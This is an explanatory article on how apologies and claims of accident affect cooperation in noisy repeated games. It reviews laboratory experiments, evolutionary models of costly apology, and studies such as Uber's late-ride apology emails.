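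Players' earnings fit this account. At the lower ratio, the most successful strategy was to defect every time and claim otherwise, which earned 0.39 points a round, while cooperative strategies earned 0.25. At the higher ratio, cooperative players earned 0.91 on average and those who always defected earned 0.84. Without messages, the two groups had earned almost the same, 0.74 and 0.75.

Persistent liars did well even at the higher ratio, earning 0.99 points a round, but only about 6% of players lied persistently. A further 22% always defected and admitted it, earning 0.80. Arechar and colleagues suggest that these players either found lying unpleasant or never learned that it would earn them more. If the second explanation is right, claims of accident should lose their value as players gain experience. There was no sign of this, but the players had only 8 to 20 games in which to learn.

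On average, believing a claim made little difference to a player's earnings. In *Communicating Intentions in Noisy Repeated Games* (2016), an earlier draft of the same study, Arechar and colleagues looked at games at the higher ratio in which the partner's first move was a defection with the message "I chose A". They compared players who always opened with honest cooperation with those who had no consistent opening. The honest cooperators earned 0.18 points a round less than the others if the partner's claim was a lie and 0.30 more if it was true. On those figures, trusting a claim raises average earnings when more than 37.5% of claims are true, and 20 of the 53 claims that these players met were true, or 38%. The sample is small, and the published article leaves the comparison out.

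Arechar and colleagues call their overall interpretation tentative, and they compared only two ratios. Cooperation can also differ widely between groups of players for other reasons. At the higher ratio without messages, the Nottingham participants cooperated much less than Harvard participants had in an identical game.

### Talking once, or before every round

In Dvorak and Fehrler's experiment, some pairs couldn't talk, some could chat freely before the first round of each game, and others could do so before every round.

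They combined each of these with three kinds of monitoring. In all three, noise could turn a cooperative action into a bad result for the partner, or the reverse. Under perfect monitoring, players saw the partner's action as well as the result, so they always knew what the partner had meant to do. Under public monitoring, both players saw both results but not each other's actions. Under private monitoring, each saw only the result that they had received. (Dvorak and Fehrler describe Arechar and colleagues' game as private monitoring, but both players in it saw both moves as carried out, which makes it public in the sense used here.)

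Chatting before the first round greatly increased cooperation under all three kinds of monitoring. With perfect monitoring, cooperation stayed high, and talking again before later rounds added little. With public or private monitoring, cooperation started high but fell much faster, unless the players could talk before every round.

Players under perfect monitoring also suffered bad results from noise, so bad luck alone can't explain the decline. Under public or private monitoring, the first bad result makes players who agreed at the start to cooperate wonder whether the other has broken the agreement. If they can talk before the next round, they have a chance to clear this up before anyone retaliates.

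Under private monitoring, the injured player also has to mention the bad outcome. In Dvorak and Fehrler's experiment, many participants truthfully reported what they had received. However, Dvorak and Fehrler chose payoffs under which truthful reporting could be part of an equilibrium, so the experiment provides little evidence about games in which people gain by misreporting.

People who could chat became more lenient (less likely to retaliate after a single bad result) and more forgiving (more willing to cooperate again after retaliating). This result was uncertain beforehand, because promises and apologies had affected cooperation in experiments without noise, but in other studies people had behaved more selfishly when they could blame the outcome on noise.

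The benefit of the first chat probably has little to do with accidents. Andres (2023), in *Communication in the Infinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied games without noise and argues that talk makes people more confident, though never certain, that their partner will cooperate. Suppose Ben and Ann play without noise, and Ben thinks Ann is equally likely to use Grim or always defect. It then makes sense for him to use Grim only if the chance of another round is at least 0.5. If talking to her raises his confidence that she will use Grim to 80%, a chance of 0.38 is enough.

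In Andres's experiment, people cooperated more when they could talk. With or without talk, they also cooperated more when a cooperator lost less to a defecting partner. This suggests that talking left them unsure whether their partner would cooperate, because the size of that loss would not matter to someone who was certain.

### Talking about the noise itself

Tazelaar, Van Lange and Ouwerkerk, who ran the coin experiment, later tested what happens when people can communicate about the noise. *How to cope with "noise" in social dilemmas* (2004) reports two studies of noise that made behaviour look less cooperative than intended. In the first, noise made people think worse of their partner's intentions and cooperate less, and communication about the noise reduced both effects.

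In the second study, this pattern appeared only among people with low trust. That fits the earlier point that a message adds little when q is already high.

A message can help a person who is too pessimistic about a partner, but it can't and shouldn't do much for someone who is right to be pessimistic. This is why low trust seems to have the opposite effect in Arechar and colleagues' experiment, where messages did not increase cooperation at the ratio that gave people most reason for suspicion. The suspicion was accurate, because 92% of the claimed accidents at that ratio were lies.

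Tazelaar and colleagues also used a statistical analysis to examine how communication raised cooperation. The results suggest that it improved people's impressions of their partner's intentions and strengthened their wish for an outcome that was good for both. The data fit this explanation, but the analysis can't rule out that people thought better of their partners because they were already cooperating more.

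### Faces instead of words

People also react to a defection with their faces, which they control less than their words. In *Real-time Facial Communication Restores Cooperation After Defection in Social Dilemmas* (Oudah and Wooders, 2026), 172 students played a prisoner's dilemma in fixed pairs for at least 30 rounds while software tracked their expressions through a webcam. Half of the students saw their partner's strongest expression on screen as a simple cartoon face, which changed as the game went on, and the others saw no face.

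Students who saw faces cooperated more overall. They were more likely to cooperate after a defection, whether their partner's or their own. After cooperation, the groups did not differ significantly. Students who saw faces were also more likely to describe their partner as forgiving.

Oudah and Wooders suggest that a sad face may signal to the partner that a defection was unintentional, or that the defector regrets it. But the computer never changed anyone's move in this game, so apart from occasional wrong clicks, every defection was deliberate. The experiment therefore can't show whether faces help people recognise accidents. It may show that faces make people more willing to go on after a deliberate defection, which would help pairs recover from a quarrel but could also help a player exploit a partner.

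The evidence is also weaker than the reported significance (p < 0.001) suggests. The regression lists 86 players, although 172 took part, so it seems to have treated two people from different groups as one person. The estimated effect is 0.47, and judging by the reported variation between players, its standard error should be at least 0.2 rather than 0.07. Paired players also influenced each other, which increases the uncertainty. In addition, the researchers ran the two conditions about five months apart.

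Even on Oudah and Wooders's own figures, faces mattered much less than behaviour. The estimated effect of seeing faces fell from 0.47 to 0.19 once they accounted for what both players had done in the previous round. The partner's cooperation in that round had an effect of 2.76 on the same scale. When they also included all the expressions, no single expression reliably predicted cooperation.

### Fixed messages and free chat

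Talk can probably do more for cooperation than Arechar and colleagues found. The economists Cooper and Kühn tested limited sets of messages in another game where cooperation could be an equilibrium, and concluded that such messages are a poor substitute for chat. Giving people more rounds of messages to make agreement easier didn't increase cooperation. Arechar and colleagues cite an experiment on contributions to a group fund in which chat rooms worked almost as well as meeting face to face, while exchanging numbers by computer had no effect.

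Fixed messages let researchers know exactly when a player is lying. Arechar and colleagues could calculate that 24% of claimed accidents were real because each claim had only one meaning and the computer had recorded the true choice. In a free chat, a player might apologise, promise to cooperate and threaten to retaliate before a single move. Researchers can sort the messages by content afterwards, but they can't easily tell which part of the conversation persuaded the partner.

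The experiments also differ in whether people could talk about the past or the future. The message "I chose A" refers to a move that the partner has just seen. It isn't a promise about the next move, though the partner may expect the same move again. A chat before the first round can only be about the future, while a chat before each later round can cover both.

Only the last of these kept cooperation stable under noise. Accounts of past mistakes may explain this, but so may promises, which those players could renew every round. Dvorak and Fehrler could not separate the two explanations because they had no group that could discuss only what had already happened. A cleaner test would let some pairs discuss only the last round and others only the next, with the same noise for both.

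In Arechar and colleagues' experiment, everyone had to send one of a fixed set of messages every round, and almost nobody who chose to cooperate claimed to have defected. Practically every accidental defection therefore came with a claim that it was an accident. Outside the laboratory, even an honest person who forgets a favour or misses a deadline has to notice the mistake and then decide to mention it. If many people never do, their partners will punish more accidents than players did in the experiment.

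## Costly apology: how high the price must be

In Arechar and colleagues' experiment, players could claim an accident at no cost, and most of the claims were false. Charging for apologies might deter liars, but people who made real mistakes would have to pay too. The price therefore has to be high enough to deter a cheat and low enough that an honest partner would rather pay it than lose the relationship.

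### The floor and the ceiling

Suppose Ben forgives Ann for defecting if she apologises by giving up k points, and never cooperates with her again if she doesn't. Ann earns 2 points a round by cooperating and 3 − k by defecting and apologising every round. Defecting is therefore worse for her whenever k is more than 1, the number of points she gives up by cooperating.

Noise doesn't change this floor. At e = 0.05, Ann's chance of defecting is 0.95 if she means to defect and 0.05 if she means to cooperate. On average, meaning to defect therefore saves her 0.9 points but loses her an extra 0.9k in apologies, so she is still worse off if k is above 1.

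The forum post *Guilt* describes a hypothetical attorney, Mr. Dewey, who whips himself in public to show remorse. A rival who swindles people could copy him, but she would have to whip herself after every swindle, so she would do better to stop swindling.

An apology can require at most as many points as forgiveness is worth to the player who slipped. Ann can expect another w(b − c)/(1 − w) = 0.9 × 2/0.1 = 18 points from the rest of the game if she apologizes and none if she doesn't, so she will give up as many as 18 points to apologize.

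That figure assumes no further accidents. With 5% noise, the ceiling drops to about 16.2 if the payment goes to Ben, and to 11.2 if Ann destroys it, because she will have to pay for her later slips but won't receive anything for Ben's. Both figures assume that Ben would otherwise cut her off. Forgiveness is worth only 9.9 points to Ann if he would instead start the tit-for-tat alternation, and 2.7 if he would retaliate once and then resume cooperating. A partner who is known to be lenient therefore can't demand a large payment with an apology.

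### What a payment tells the victim

At a price of 1.1 points, Ann has no reason to defect on purpose. But some partners may defect out of habit, whatever the incentives. A habitual defector who pays the price gets Ben's cooperation for one more round, which is worth 3 × 0.9 = 2.7 points to her. At 1.1 she will pay every time, just as an honest player would after a mistake, so Ben can't use the apology to tell them apart. He can do so only if the apology costs more than 2.7 points.

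A price between 1 and 2.7 can still help Ben, because it gives everyone who responds to incentives a reason to cooperate. This raises q, the share of partners who mean well, so a given defection is more likely to be an accident, even if every deliberate defector apologises.

A payment is also poor evidence of what Ann meant to do. Once she has defected, she keeps the point she saved whether or not she apologises. If she defected in anger and now wants to go back to cooperating, forgiveness is worth as much to her as it would be if she had defected by mistake. So even at a price of 5, Ben learns mainly that she expects to cooperate from now on, which may well matter more to him than what she originally intended.

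### Destroying the payment or handing it over

If Ann destroys 1.1 points after each slip, she wastes 0.05 × 1.1 = 0.055 points a round on average, about 3% of her earnings. Ben wastes the same on his own slips. At a separating price of 2.8, each would waste about 7% of their earnings.

These losses are small, but Ben could deter Ann with a smaller loss by retaliating at random. He needs to retaliate after only about 41% of her defections, as calculated in the section on cheap talk, and this loses the pair about 0.7 points per accident. Ann loses a point on average, but Ben saves some of it because he doesn't have to help her in the rounds when he retaliates. Points destroyed as an apology save nobody anything. The main advantage of such an apology is that nobody has to defect deliberately, so there is no retaliation to mistake for new hostility.

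If Ann pays Ben instead, the pair wastes nothing, and over a long game their payments to each other roughly cancel out. But Ben now gains from complaining. He can't invent a slip in this game, because both players see every move. If he alone knew what he had received, each false complaint would earn him 1.1 points. He might also try to provoke real slips, but he loses 3 points from each one, so he gains only if the price is above 3.

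The price also affects how careful Ann and Ben are. A slip saves Ann 1 point, so at a price of 1.1 it leaves her only 0.1 worse off, and she has little reason to set herself a reminder. At a price of 3 she loses 2 points per slip, the same as the pair loses together, so she has the right incentive to be careful. But Ben then loses nothing, so he has no reason to help prevent slips, for example by giving clearer instructions. For each of them to lose the full 2 points, Ann would have to pay 3 and Ben receive only 1, with the other 2 points destroyed.

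| Price | What changes above it |
|---|---|
| 1 | Defecting and apologising earns less than cooperating |
| 2.7 | A habitual defector would rather lose the partner than pay |
| 3 | The victim gains from a slip, if the payment goes to him |
| 11.2 | An honest player refuses to pay, if the payment is destroyed |
| 16.2 | An honest player refuses to pay, if the payment goes to the victim |

### Apologies inside an agreement

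The floor of 1 also appears in models whose players don't calculate anything. In evolutionary game theory, members of a simulated population play each other using simple strategies, and the strategies that earn more spread as other players imitate them.

In *Good agreements make good friends* (2013), Han, Pereira, Santos and Lenaerts modelled a single prisoner's dilemma in which a player could first pay to arrange an agreement to cooperate. Anyone who accepted and then defected owed compensation. Such agreements spread if arranging them cost little compared with cooperating. *Employing AI to Better Understand Our Morals* (Pereira, Han and Lopes, 2021) reviews this work and adds that the compensation must be high enough. Raising it beyond roughly the arranging cost plus the benefit of cooperation brings no further gain.

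The same four researchers added apologies to the repeated game that year in *Why is it so hard to say sorry?*. Rosenstock and O’Connor (2018), in *When It’s Good to Feel Bad*, list that model among those in which apologies can work if they are costly.

In *Apology and forgiveness evolve to resolve failures in cooperative agreements*, Martinez-Vaquero, Han and colleagues (2015) examined how costly an apology must be. They simulated a population of 100 players whose games lasted ten rounds on average. A player who cooperated lost 1 point and gave the partner 2.

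1. A player may propose an agreement to cooperate in every round, which costs 0.25 points to set up. If both propose it, they share the cost.
2. While the agreement lasts, the players cooperate or defect, and sometimes do the opposite of what they intended.
3. A player who has defected can apologise by paying her partner a fixed sum. If she does, the agreement continues.
4. If she doesn't, she owes her partner 4 points and the agreement ends.
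5. The players then carry on without an agreement, using a simple strategy such as tit-for-tat or constant defection.

When apologies weren't available, the most successful players proposed agreements, kept to them, and defected for the rest of the game once an agreement broke down. Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues call this revenge. Revenge did better than tit-for-tat or refusing to play on, and the population cooperated more than it did without agreements.

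When an apology cost less than 1 point, players who defected in every round and apologised each time took over, and there was less cooperation than with revenge alone. From 1 point upwards, the winners were players who cooperated, apologised for their errors and forgave others who did the same. They did best when the price was between 1 and 4 points, above the cost of cooperating and below the penalty for breaking the agreement.

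Apologising can still be worthwhile when it costs more than the penalty, though, probably because it preserves the agreement, whereas paying the penalty ends it. With a 10% error rate, honest apologisers stayed ahead until the price reached about 7, when revenge won again.

Without noise, the lower limit follows from the payoffs. Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues compare a cooperator with a defector who always apologises, and ask which earns more when the two are equally common. If both propose agreements, the cooperator wins whenever the apology costs more than c. If the defector only accepts agreements that others propose, she avoids the arranging cost ε, and the limit rises to c + 3ε/4, or about 1.19 in this game. (The formula sets the whole arranging cost against a single round of play. Over ten rounds, the extra 0.19 would shrink to about 0.02.)

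Each strategy then had its own values for how much it paid when it apologised and how much it demanded before forgiving. Demanding more than one would pay was always a losing policy, since two players who both did so would reject each other's apologies. Strategies that paid very large sums also tended to disappear. As errors became more frequent, the successful strategies' prices became more similar.

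This result depends heavily on the assumption that a player who breaks the agreement always gives up the 4 points, although the model has no court to force her to. If she could refuse, her only reason to apologise would be to avoid losing cooperation.

### Apologies that are hard to fake

The required sacrifice can be smaller because a cheat also has to convince her partner. In Rosenstock and O'Connor's model, a guilt-prone player cooperates, apologises if she defects by mistake, and forgives anyone who apologises to her. If a partner defects and doesn't apologise convincingly, she defects for the rest of the game. A faker defects in every round and apologises each time, and her partner believes each apology with probability p. Partners always believe guilt-prone players. An apology lowers the sender's payoff but doesn't raise the victim's.

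An equally costly apology is worth more to a player who wants a lasting relationship than to one who will soon offend again. Rosenstock and O'Connor give the example of two people who have each stolen a cupcake. One hopes for a long friendship with the baker, so being forgiven is worth a lot to her. The other will steal again tomorrow and have to apologise again.

Each of 10,000 simulations started from a random mixture of guilt-prone players, fakers, unconditional cooperators and unconditional defectors. Games lasted 20 rounds on average, with a 1% error rate, and defecting on a cooperator gained a player 1 point. If partners believed fakers 95% of the time, guilt-prone players took over in the largest share of simulations when an apology cost 0.4 points. If partners believed fakers 90% of the time, the best cost was 0.2 points. When partners believed fakers less often than that, any cost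 reduced the share of simulations in which guilt-prone players took over.

In Ann and Ben's game, a price below 1 can be enough if Ben detects some false apologies. Suppose he detects 5% of them and stops cooperating with anyone he catches. A deliberate defection then loses Ann an average of 0.05 × 18 = 0.9 points from future cooperation, so the price only has to cover the remaining 0.1. If Ben caught more than one false apology in 18, apologies could be free. Rosenstock and O'Connor note that Huttegger, Bruner and Zollman found the same relationship for costly signals in general, which need to cost less when they are harder to fake.

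This advantage depends on Ben never doubting an honest apology. If he also rejected 5% of honest apologies, he and Ann would lose 0.05 × 36 = 1.8 points between them per accident, more than if Ann had destroyed 1.1 points each time. People do make such mistakes. Rosenstock and O'Connor point out that guilt, unlike some emotions, has no characteristic facial expression or posture.

In Rosenstock and O'Connor's model, raising the price of apology for fakers alone always helped, while raising it for guilt-prone players usually hurt. Honest players in Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues' model could bear much higher prices, probably because they paid each other, whereas in Rosenstock and O'Connor's model no one receives the payment.

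Neither guilt nor the cost of apologising can get apologies started in every population. A population of unconditional defectors is stable in this model, because nobody in it forgives the few apologisers who arrive. A population that plays Grim is also stable, unless apologies are free. Fakers never last, but only because plain defectors, who save the cost of apologising, eventually replace them.

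Pereira and colleagues have also modelled guilt as self-punishment, which lowers a player's own payoff and need not benefit the victim. As Rosenstock and O'Connor describe it, players punish themselves when their partner is also prone to guilt. Such models can show when guilty behaviour benefits a player but, as Rosenstock and O'Connor acknowledge, not that the player has to feel anything.

### When good and bad partners face the same price

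So far, a costly apology has worked because honest partners gain more from being forgiven. *Apologies as Signals* (Ho, 2012) describes a model in which an apology can be informative even if a good partner gives up at least as much as a bad one to make it. One person relies on another in an ongoing relationship, as a patient relies on a doctor or a homeowner on a contractor. The homeowner doesn't know how suitable the contractor is, and no contract covers everything that might go wrong. Contractors differ in two respects, so good and bad ones can fail in different situations, and whether they apologise depends on the situation.

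Suppose, with invented numbers, that a contractor misses a deadline either because a supplier let him down or because he took a better-paid job. The client's trust is worth 5 to him in the first case, because he still needs the client, but only 1 in the second. An apology costs any contractor 2. Both good and bad contractors will therefore apologise after a supplier's failure and stay silent after taking the other job.

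Suppose also that suppliers cause 80% of good contractors' failures but only 30% of bad contractors' failures. If the client initially thinks the contractor is equally likely to be good or bad, an apology raises the chance that he is good to 73%, and silence lowers it to 22%. If suppliers caused the same share of failures for both kinds of contractor, the client would learn nothing from the apology about which kind he had hired.

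Ho's theory predicts that people apologise more in long relationships, early in a relationship, and when the two sides are well matched. A longer relationship leaves more to save, so Ann would give up as many as 18 points to apologise at w = 0.9, but at most 2 at w = 0.5. A good match also gives both sides more to lose.

Apologies matter more early on because opinions are still easy to change. If the client is already 99% sure that the contractor is good, the contractor's silence after an error only lowers that to about 97%, so he may as well keep the 2 points he would have to give up to apologize.

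Ho tested these predictions on students playing an investment game that depended on trust, in which they could apologise if the investment failed. They apologised more often in all three of the predicted circumstances. That fits the theory, but people might also apologise more to long-standing partners out of politeness, and how often they apologise doesn't show whether its cost makes an apology believable. *Toward an Understanding of the Economics of Apologies* (Halperin, Ho and colleagues, 2019) reports a later experiment, based on the theory, with 1.5 million Uber customers.

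An apology can be costly without involving money. In a summary for general readers, Ho lists several kinds of apology and what makes each one hard to give. Flowers cost money, while saying "I am an idiot" somewhat damages the speaker's reputation for competence. People who watched a video of Bill Clinton apologising for the Lewinsky affair liked him more afterwards but were less inclined to vote for him. Ho even argues that public jeering is what makes apologies effective.

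A player who promises "I will never do it again" faces a penalty only if she defects again. Suppose Ben forgives Ann once on that basis and will cut her off the next time she defects. She has about a 31% chance of slipping again before the game ends if she means to cooperate, and about a 90% chance of being caught if she means to defect. The expected penalty is therefore much smaller for an honest player, even though the promise and the punishment are the same.

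An apology can also cost too much. American doctors often avoided apologising because they feared lawsuits, so many states passed laws that kept doctors' apologies out of court. Ho and Elaine Liu compared malpractice claims before and after these laws. Patients filed 16% to 18% fewer claims, and cases settled 19% to 20% faster. These results suggest that lowering the cost of an apology doesn't always make it less convincing. Before the laws, the legal risk was probably so high that even honest doctors kept quiet, although the study measured claims rather than apologies.

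### A rich offender

Paying 1.1 points to save 1 is a bad deal for Ann even if she has a million points, so wealth alone doesn't make an apology too cheap. The problem arises when she pays with one thing and saves another.

Suppose cooperating takes an hour of work and saves the partner three hours, and people apologise with money. Ann's hour is worth $100 to her and Ben's is worth $20 to him, so an apology must cost more than $100 to deter Ann from defecting deliberately. If Ben slips, he will pay up to $360, the value of 18 of his hours. A single price of $110 works for both. If Ann's hour were worth $400, no single price would work, because a price high enough to deter her would exceed the $360 Ben would pay.

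Ben could ask Ann for hours of her time instead of money, or he could let her compensate him. If she pays him $60 each time, he has lost nothing and needn't care whether she meant to miss the appointment. But if she gives the $60 to charity, he still bears the loss and has learned only that $60 means little to her.

### A relationship that is about to end

As the chance of another round (w) falls, the most an honest player will pay to apologize gets closer to the most a habitual defector will pay. These limits are 2 and 1.5 at w = 0.5, and both are 1 at w = 1/3. Below 1/3, no price can separate honest players from habitual defectors. Grim players would also do better to defect from the start below that point, so an apology can't sustain cooperation in a relationship that was already too short to support it.

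If both players know that a round is the last one, Ann has no reason to pay for a defection in it. She could leave a deposit at the start and lose it if she defects. A deposit of 1.1 points would deter her even in the final round. Using a deposit would also solve the problem of collecting the penalty in Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues' model, but the players would need someone they both trusted to hold it.

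### A payment that nobody sees

If Ben can't tell whether Ann has destroyed 1.1 points, she can claim she did and keep them, which makes her costly apology cheap talk. Suppose he sometimes discovers the lie and then ends the relationship. Lying saves her 1.1 points but risks 18, so she will destroy the points only if his chance of finding out is above about 6%. Finding out requires checking, which also takes resources.

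Paying Ben directly avoids most of this, since he can count his own points. Outside the game, he sees what he receives, but that may be worth more than what Ann gave up, for example if she gives him flowers from her own garden.

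## How people respond to apologies

The prices in the previous section are based on the assumption that Ben forgives Ann when she pays enough and refuses when she doesn't. Real victims can respond in other ways. For example, Ben might think Ann is sincere and tell her he forgives her, but still stop cooperating with her. Only resuming cooperation puts his own points at risk. Researchers have measured whether victims think an apology is sincere, whether they say they forgive, and whether they resume cooperating. An apology that improves one of these responses may do little for the others.

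### What makes an apology seem sincere

*Do Sincere Apologies Need to Be Costly?* (Ohtsubo and Watanabe, 2009) starts from a price range much like the one for Ann and Ben. The two psychologists therefore expected humans to have evolved a sensitivity to what an apology costs, and tested this on Japanese students.

In one experiment, 60 students imagined that a friend had borrowed their electronic dictionary and forgotten to return it. They thought the friend was more sincere if the friend bought them lunch as well as apologising. But the free lunch might have put them in a better mood, so in a second experiment, 77 students read about friends who made sacrifices that benefited nobody, such as changing a flight to come back and apologise sooner. These friends also seemed more sincere than friends who apologised when they next happened to meet.

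The third experiment used real money. Each of 42 students was told that a partner, who was secretly fictitious, had kept 800 of 1,000 yen and given them 200. They then received the same handwritten message, "I am sorry but I had no choice." Half of them believed the partner had paid 500 yen to send it, and that nobody had received this money. These students rated the apology's sincerity 4.05 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.81 among those who got a free one. Seven of the 21 students who received the free apology then sent a complaint, compared with one of the 21 who received the paid one.

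The payment may not explain the whole difference. Partners who paid could write their own message, while the others had to copy one from a list. Students may have trusted a personal message more than a copied one, even though the words were identical.

Ohtsubo and Watanabe found evidence against two other explanations in small follow-up experiments. In one, a partner had treated two people unfairly but had paid to apologise to only one of them. Participants thought the partner more sincere when the paid apology was to them, so they weren't just judging the partner's general character. In the other, an offender lost an hour either by waiting outside the victim's workplace to apologise or because of a train accident. The offender who waited scored 4.67 for sincerity and the one delayed by the accident scored 3.41, so to seem more sincere, the offender had to accept the inconvenience for the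 sake of the apology, not just suffer it.

In *Are costly apologies universally perceived as being sincere?*, Ohtsubo, Watanabe and colleagues (2012) repeated the comparison in Chile, China, Indonesia, Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea and the United States, using imagined offences. Costly apologies seemed more sincere to people in all seven countries, and to Buddhists, Christians and Muslims.

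Even trivial effort may help an apology. Lev‐Ari (2025), in *Sorries seem to have the harder words*, compared 50 social media apologies with other posts by the same people and found that the words in the apologies were about one letter longer. In a second test, 49 readers ranked apologies with longer words as more apologetic than versions with shorter words and nearly the same meaning. Typing a few extra letters is too easy to deter someone insincere, so people seem to respond to signs of effort even when they are very weak evidence of sincerity.

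### From sincerity to forgiveness

An apology that seems more sincere doesn't always make victims more willing to forgive. In another follow-up, Ohtsubo and Watanabe told students that the friend could not have foreseen the harm. The students still rated the costly apology as more sincere (4.20 against 3.70), but they were hardly more willing to forgive (4.06 against 3.83), and that difference could easily be due to chance. They already had good reason to believe that the harm was unintended, so the apology added little evidence of that.

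In *Experimental evidence that apologies promote forgiveness by communicating relationship value*, Forster, Billingsley and colleagues (2021) think apologies work largely by making the offender seem a more valuable partner. They put about 970 people into online groups with strangers. Each participant had a personal conversation with one group member, which made them feel closer to that person. Later, either that person or another member insulted an essay the participant had written. Half the time, the insulter then apologised and offered compensation.

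Participants who received the apology valued the insulter more and were more forgiving. The apology made less difference if it came from the person they had talked to. Forster and colleagues take this as evidence that closeness and apologies both work by raising how much people value the insulter, so the apology had a smaller effect when the conversation had already done this.

That is plausible, but there could also be a ceiling effect. People who are already close to forgiving someone can't become much more forgiving, whatever they learn from the apology. Forgiving the insulter may also have led participants to rate them more highly, rather than the other way round.

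About 400 of the participants also chose whether to continue with the insulter or a group member who had done them no harm. Forster and colleagues estimated that an apology raised the odds of choosing the insulter by about 32%, but the data are compatible with an increase of anywhere from 2% to 71%. The evidence for an effect on stated forgiveness was much stronger.

If Forster and colleagues are right, victims mainly learn from an apology whether the relationship is worth continuing, which is roughly what Ben learned from Ann's payment.

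Offenders also seem to consider the value of the relationship. In *Relationship Value Promotes Costly Apology-Making*, Ohtsubo and Yagi (2015) asked 529 students how willing they would be to cancel other plans to apologise to a friend, and 311 others whether they would buy the friend lunch or a gift. Students were willing to give up more if the friend was useful to them for goals such as studying or finding a job, even after Ohtsubo and Yagi allowed for how close the friendship was.

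A friend's usefulness didn't reliably predict whether students would simply say sorry, so the friend would have learned little about it from an apology alone. Students who expected forgiveness anyway also offered less compensation, which fits the theory that a lenient partner can't demand much. The link between usefulness and compensation was modest, though. When Ohtsubo and Yagi asked about real offences, one survey found the link and another did not.

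### Why liars pass up a free apology

If a free apology helps the sender, every offender has a reason to send one. *Neural Correlates of Receiving an Apology and Active Forgiveness* (Strang, Utikal and colleagues, 2014) used a game in which people could send a free apology.

1. One player answers a multiple-choice question. If the answer is right, both players earn 100 points.
2. If it is wrong, the partner earns only 50, and the player who answered earns at least 110. It therefore pays to get the question wrong on purpose.
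3. That player can then send a free message, which may contain an apology.
4. The partner decides whether to forgive. Forgiveness raises the offender's earnings from 110 to 140 and doesn't affect the partner's.

Partners played in a brain scanner. They forgave 59% of wrong answers that came with an apology and 25% of those that came without one. An apology was therefore worth about 10 points on average, but players apologised after only 31% of their wrong answers.

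Most of the wrong answers were probably deliberate. Players got 46% of the questions right, compared with 87% in a pilot experiment that paid people for correct answers. These figures imply that only about 13% of the wrong answers were honest mistakes. They also imply that between 21% and 35% of the deliberate offenders apologised, depending on how many of the honest players did. (This share corresponds to L, the share of deliberate defectors who claim an accident in Ann and Ben's game.)

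At least about two-thirds of the deliberate offenders therefore did not apologize, even though apologizing would have raised their expected earnings. A dislike of lying would explain this and fit Arechar and colleagues' finding that players admitted most of their deliberate defections. But some players may not have expected an apology to help.

A free apology can be evidence of an honest mistake if many deliberate offenders don't apologise. Assuming everyone who made an honest mistake apologised, honest players sent about 41% of the apologies but gave 13% of the wrong answers. Partners in this game lost nothing by forgiving a liar, and they forgave more often than even the 41% figure would justify if they had something to lose.

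Strang and colleagues chose questions that were easy but not trivial, so that a partner couldn't be sure whether a wrong answer was deliberate. They cite earlier research in which apologies helped when the offender's intention was unclear, but could backfire when the offence was obviously deliberate. Their game resembles one by Urs Fischbacher and Verena Utikal. In a VoxEU article, the Uber researchers cite Fischbacher and Utikal's 2013 paper, *On the Acceptance of Apologies*, as one of their sources for the finding that apologies can do harm if they seem insincere.

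Ben's reasoning about accidents gives one explanation. If he already knows that Ann defected on purpose, her claim that it was an accident can't make him think better of her intentions. He only learns that she is willing to lie as well as defect.

### Words, payments and renewed cooperation

A victim who resumes cooperation after an insincere apology can lose money. In 2002, William Bottom and three colleagues tested how people respond to a partner who betrays them in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. According to Lev‐Ari's summary, victims felt better and were more likely to resume cooperation if the partner apologised. Both effects were larger if the partner also offered to let the victim profit from a betrayal in return. This offer is much like contrite tit-for-tat, in which a player who defects by mistake accepts retaliation, except that the partner also announces it.

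Ohtsubo and Watanabe describe the effect of words alone in that experiment as small and note that other repeated games have given different results. Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow found in 2006 that words alone did little to restore trust. Ho found that free apologies helped, and that how much an apology cost made no significant difference. Ohtsubo and Watanabe suggest that differences in the games' payoffs may explain the disagreement. A victim who expects to gain by continuing has a reason to cooperate again, whatever he thinks of the apology.

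In 2010, Johannes Abeler and colleagues reported a field experiment with dissatisfied customers of a seller on an auction website. According to Strang and colleagues, customers forgave nearly twice as often after an apology as after an offer of money alone.

Forgiving in this case meant changing the seller's rating, and Halperin and colleagues point out that a customer gives up almost nothing by doing so. The seller also offered the money in exchange for a better rating, so the offer may have looked like a bribe. The result shows stated forgiveness rather than resumed cooperation, because customers could improve their ratings without buying from the seller again.

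### Late Uber rides

In a 2017 experiment, Halperin and colleagues tracked the spending of Uber riders in six of the company's largest markets who had arrived much later than the app first estimated. A ride counted as late if its delay was among the worst 5% in its city, which usually meant at least 10 to 15 minutes. By comparing similar riders, they estimated that a late ride reduces a customer's later spending by 5% to 10% if Uber doesn't apologise.

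An hour after the late ride, the rider received either no email or one of seven kinds. In three of them, Uber apologised without offering a coupon. It gave a basic apology in one, admitted in another that the estimate was its fault, and said in the third that it was working hard to provide reliable arrival times. Three more emails combined the same apologies with a $5 coupon, and the seventh offered only the coupon. Halperin and colleagues then tracked each rider's spending for 84 days.

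The table shows how spending changed compared with riders who received no email, in percent and after subtracting all discounts.

| Email | After 7 days | After 28 days | After 84 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic apology | +0.7 | −0.5 | −0.9 |
| Basic apology and $5 | +1.5 | +1.5 | +0.9 |
| Admission of fault | +0.6 | −0.3 | −0.6 |
| Admission of fault and $5 | +1.3 | +1.1 | +1.1 |
| Promise to do better | −0.2 | −1.3 | −1.4 |
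| Promise to do better and $5 | +0.8 | +0.1 | −0.6 |
| $5 alone | +1.5 | +0.5 | +0.8 |

Despite the huge sample, most of these differences could be due to chance, because their standard errors are 0.5 to 0.8 percentage points. The coupon's effects in the first week are the clearest. At best, it increased spending by 1.5%, or 15% to 30% of the estimated loss from a late ride. Adding an apology to the coupon made no clear difference.

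When Halperin and colleagues combined the three apologies sent without a coupon, the effect was significantly negative by day 84. However, riders opened only about 30% of the emails, and the subject lines highlighted the $5 when there was a coupon. The experiment therefore compared money that riders could see in the subject line with apologies that most of them never read in full.

Coupons might increase spending even if nobody sees them as an apology. To check this, Halperin and colleagues used another Uber experiment, which sent $5 coupons at random times. Those coupons reduced net spending by an estimated 8.3%, a much worse result than for coupons sent after late rides. But riders could use the random coupon repeatedly for a week, while the one sent after a late ride worked only once. Riders in the main experiment took nearly three trips in the week after a late ride. A reusable coupon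 could therefore have given them large discounts on trips they would have taken anyway, which alone might explain the drop in net spending.

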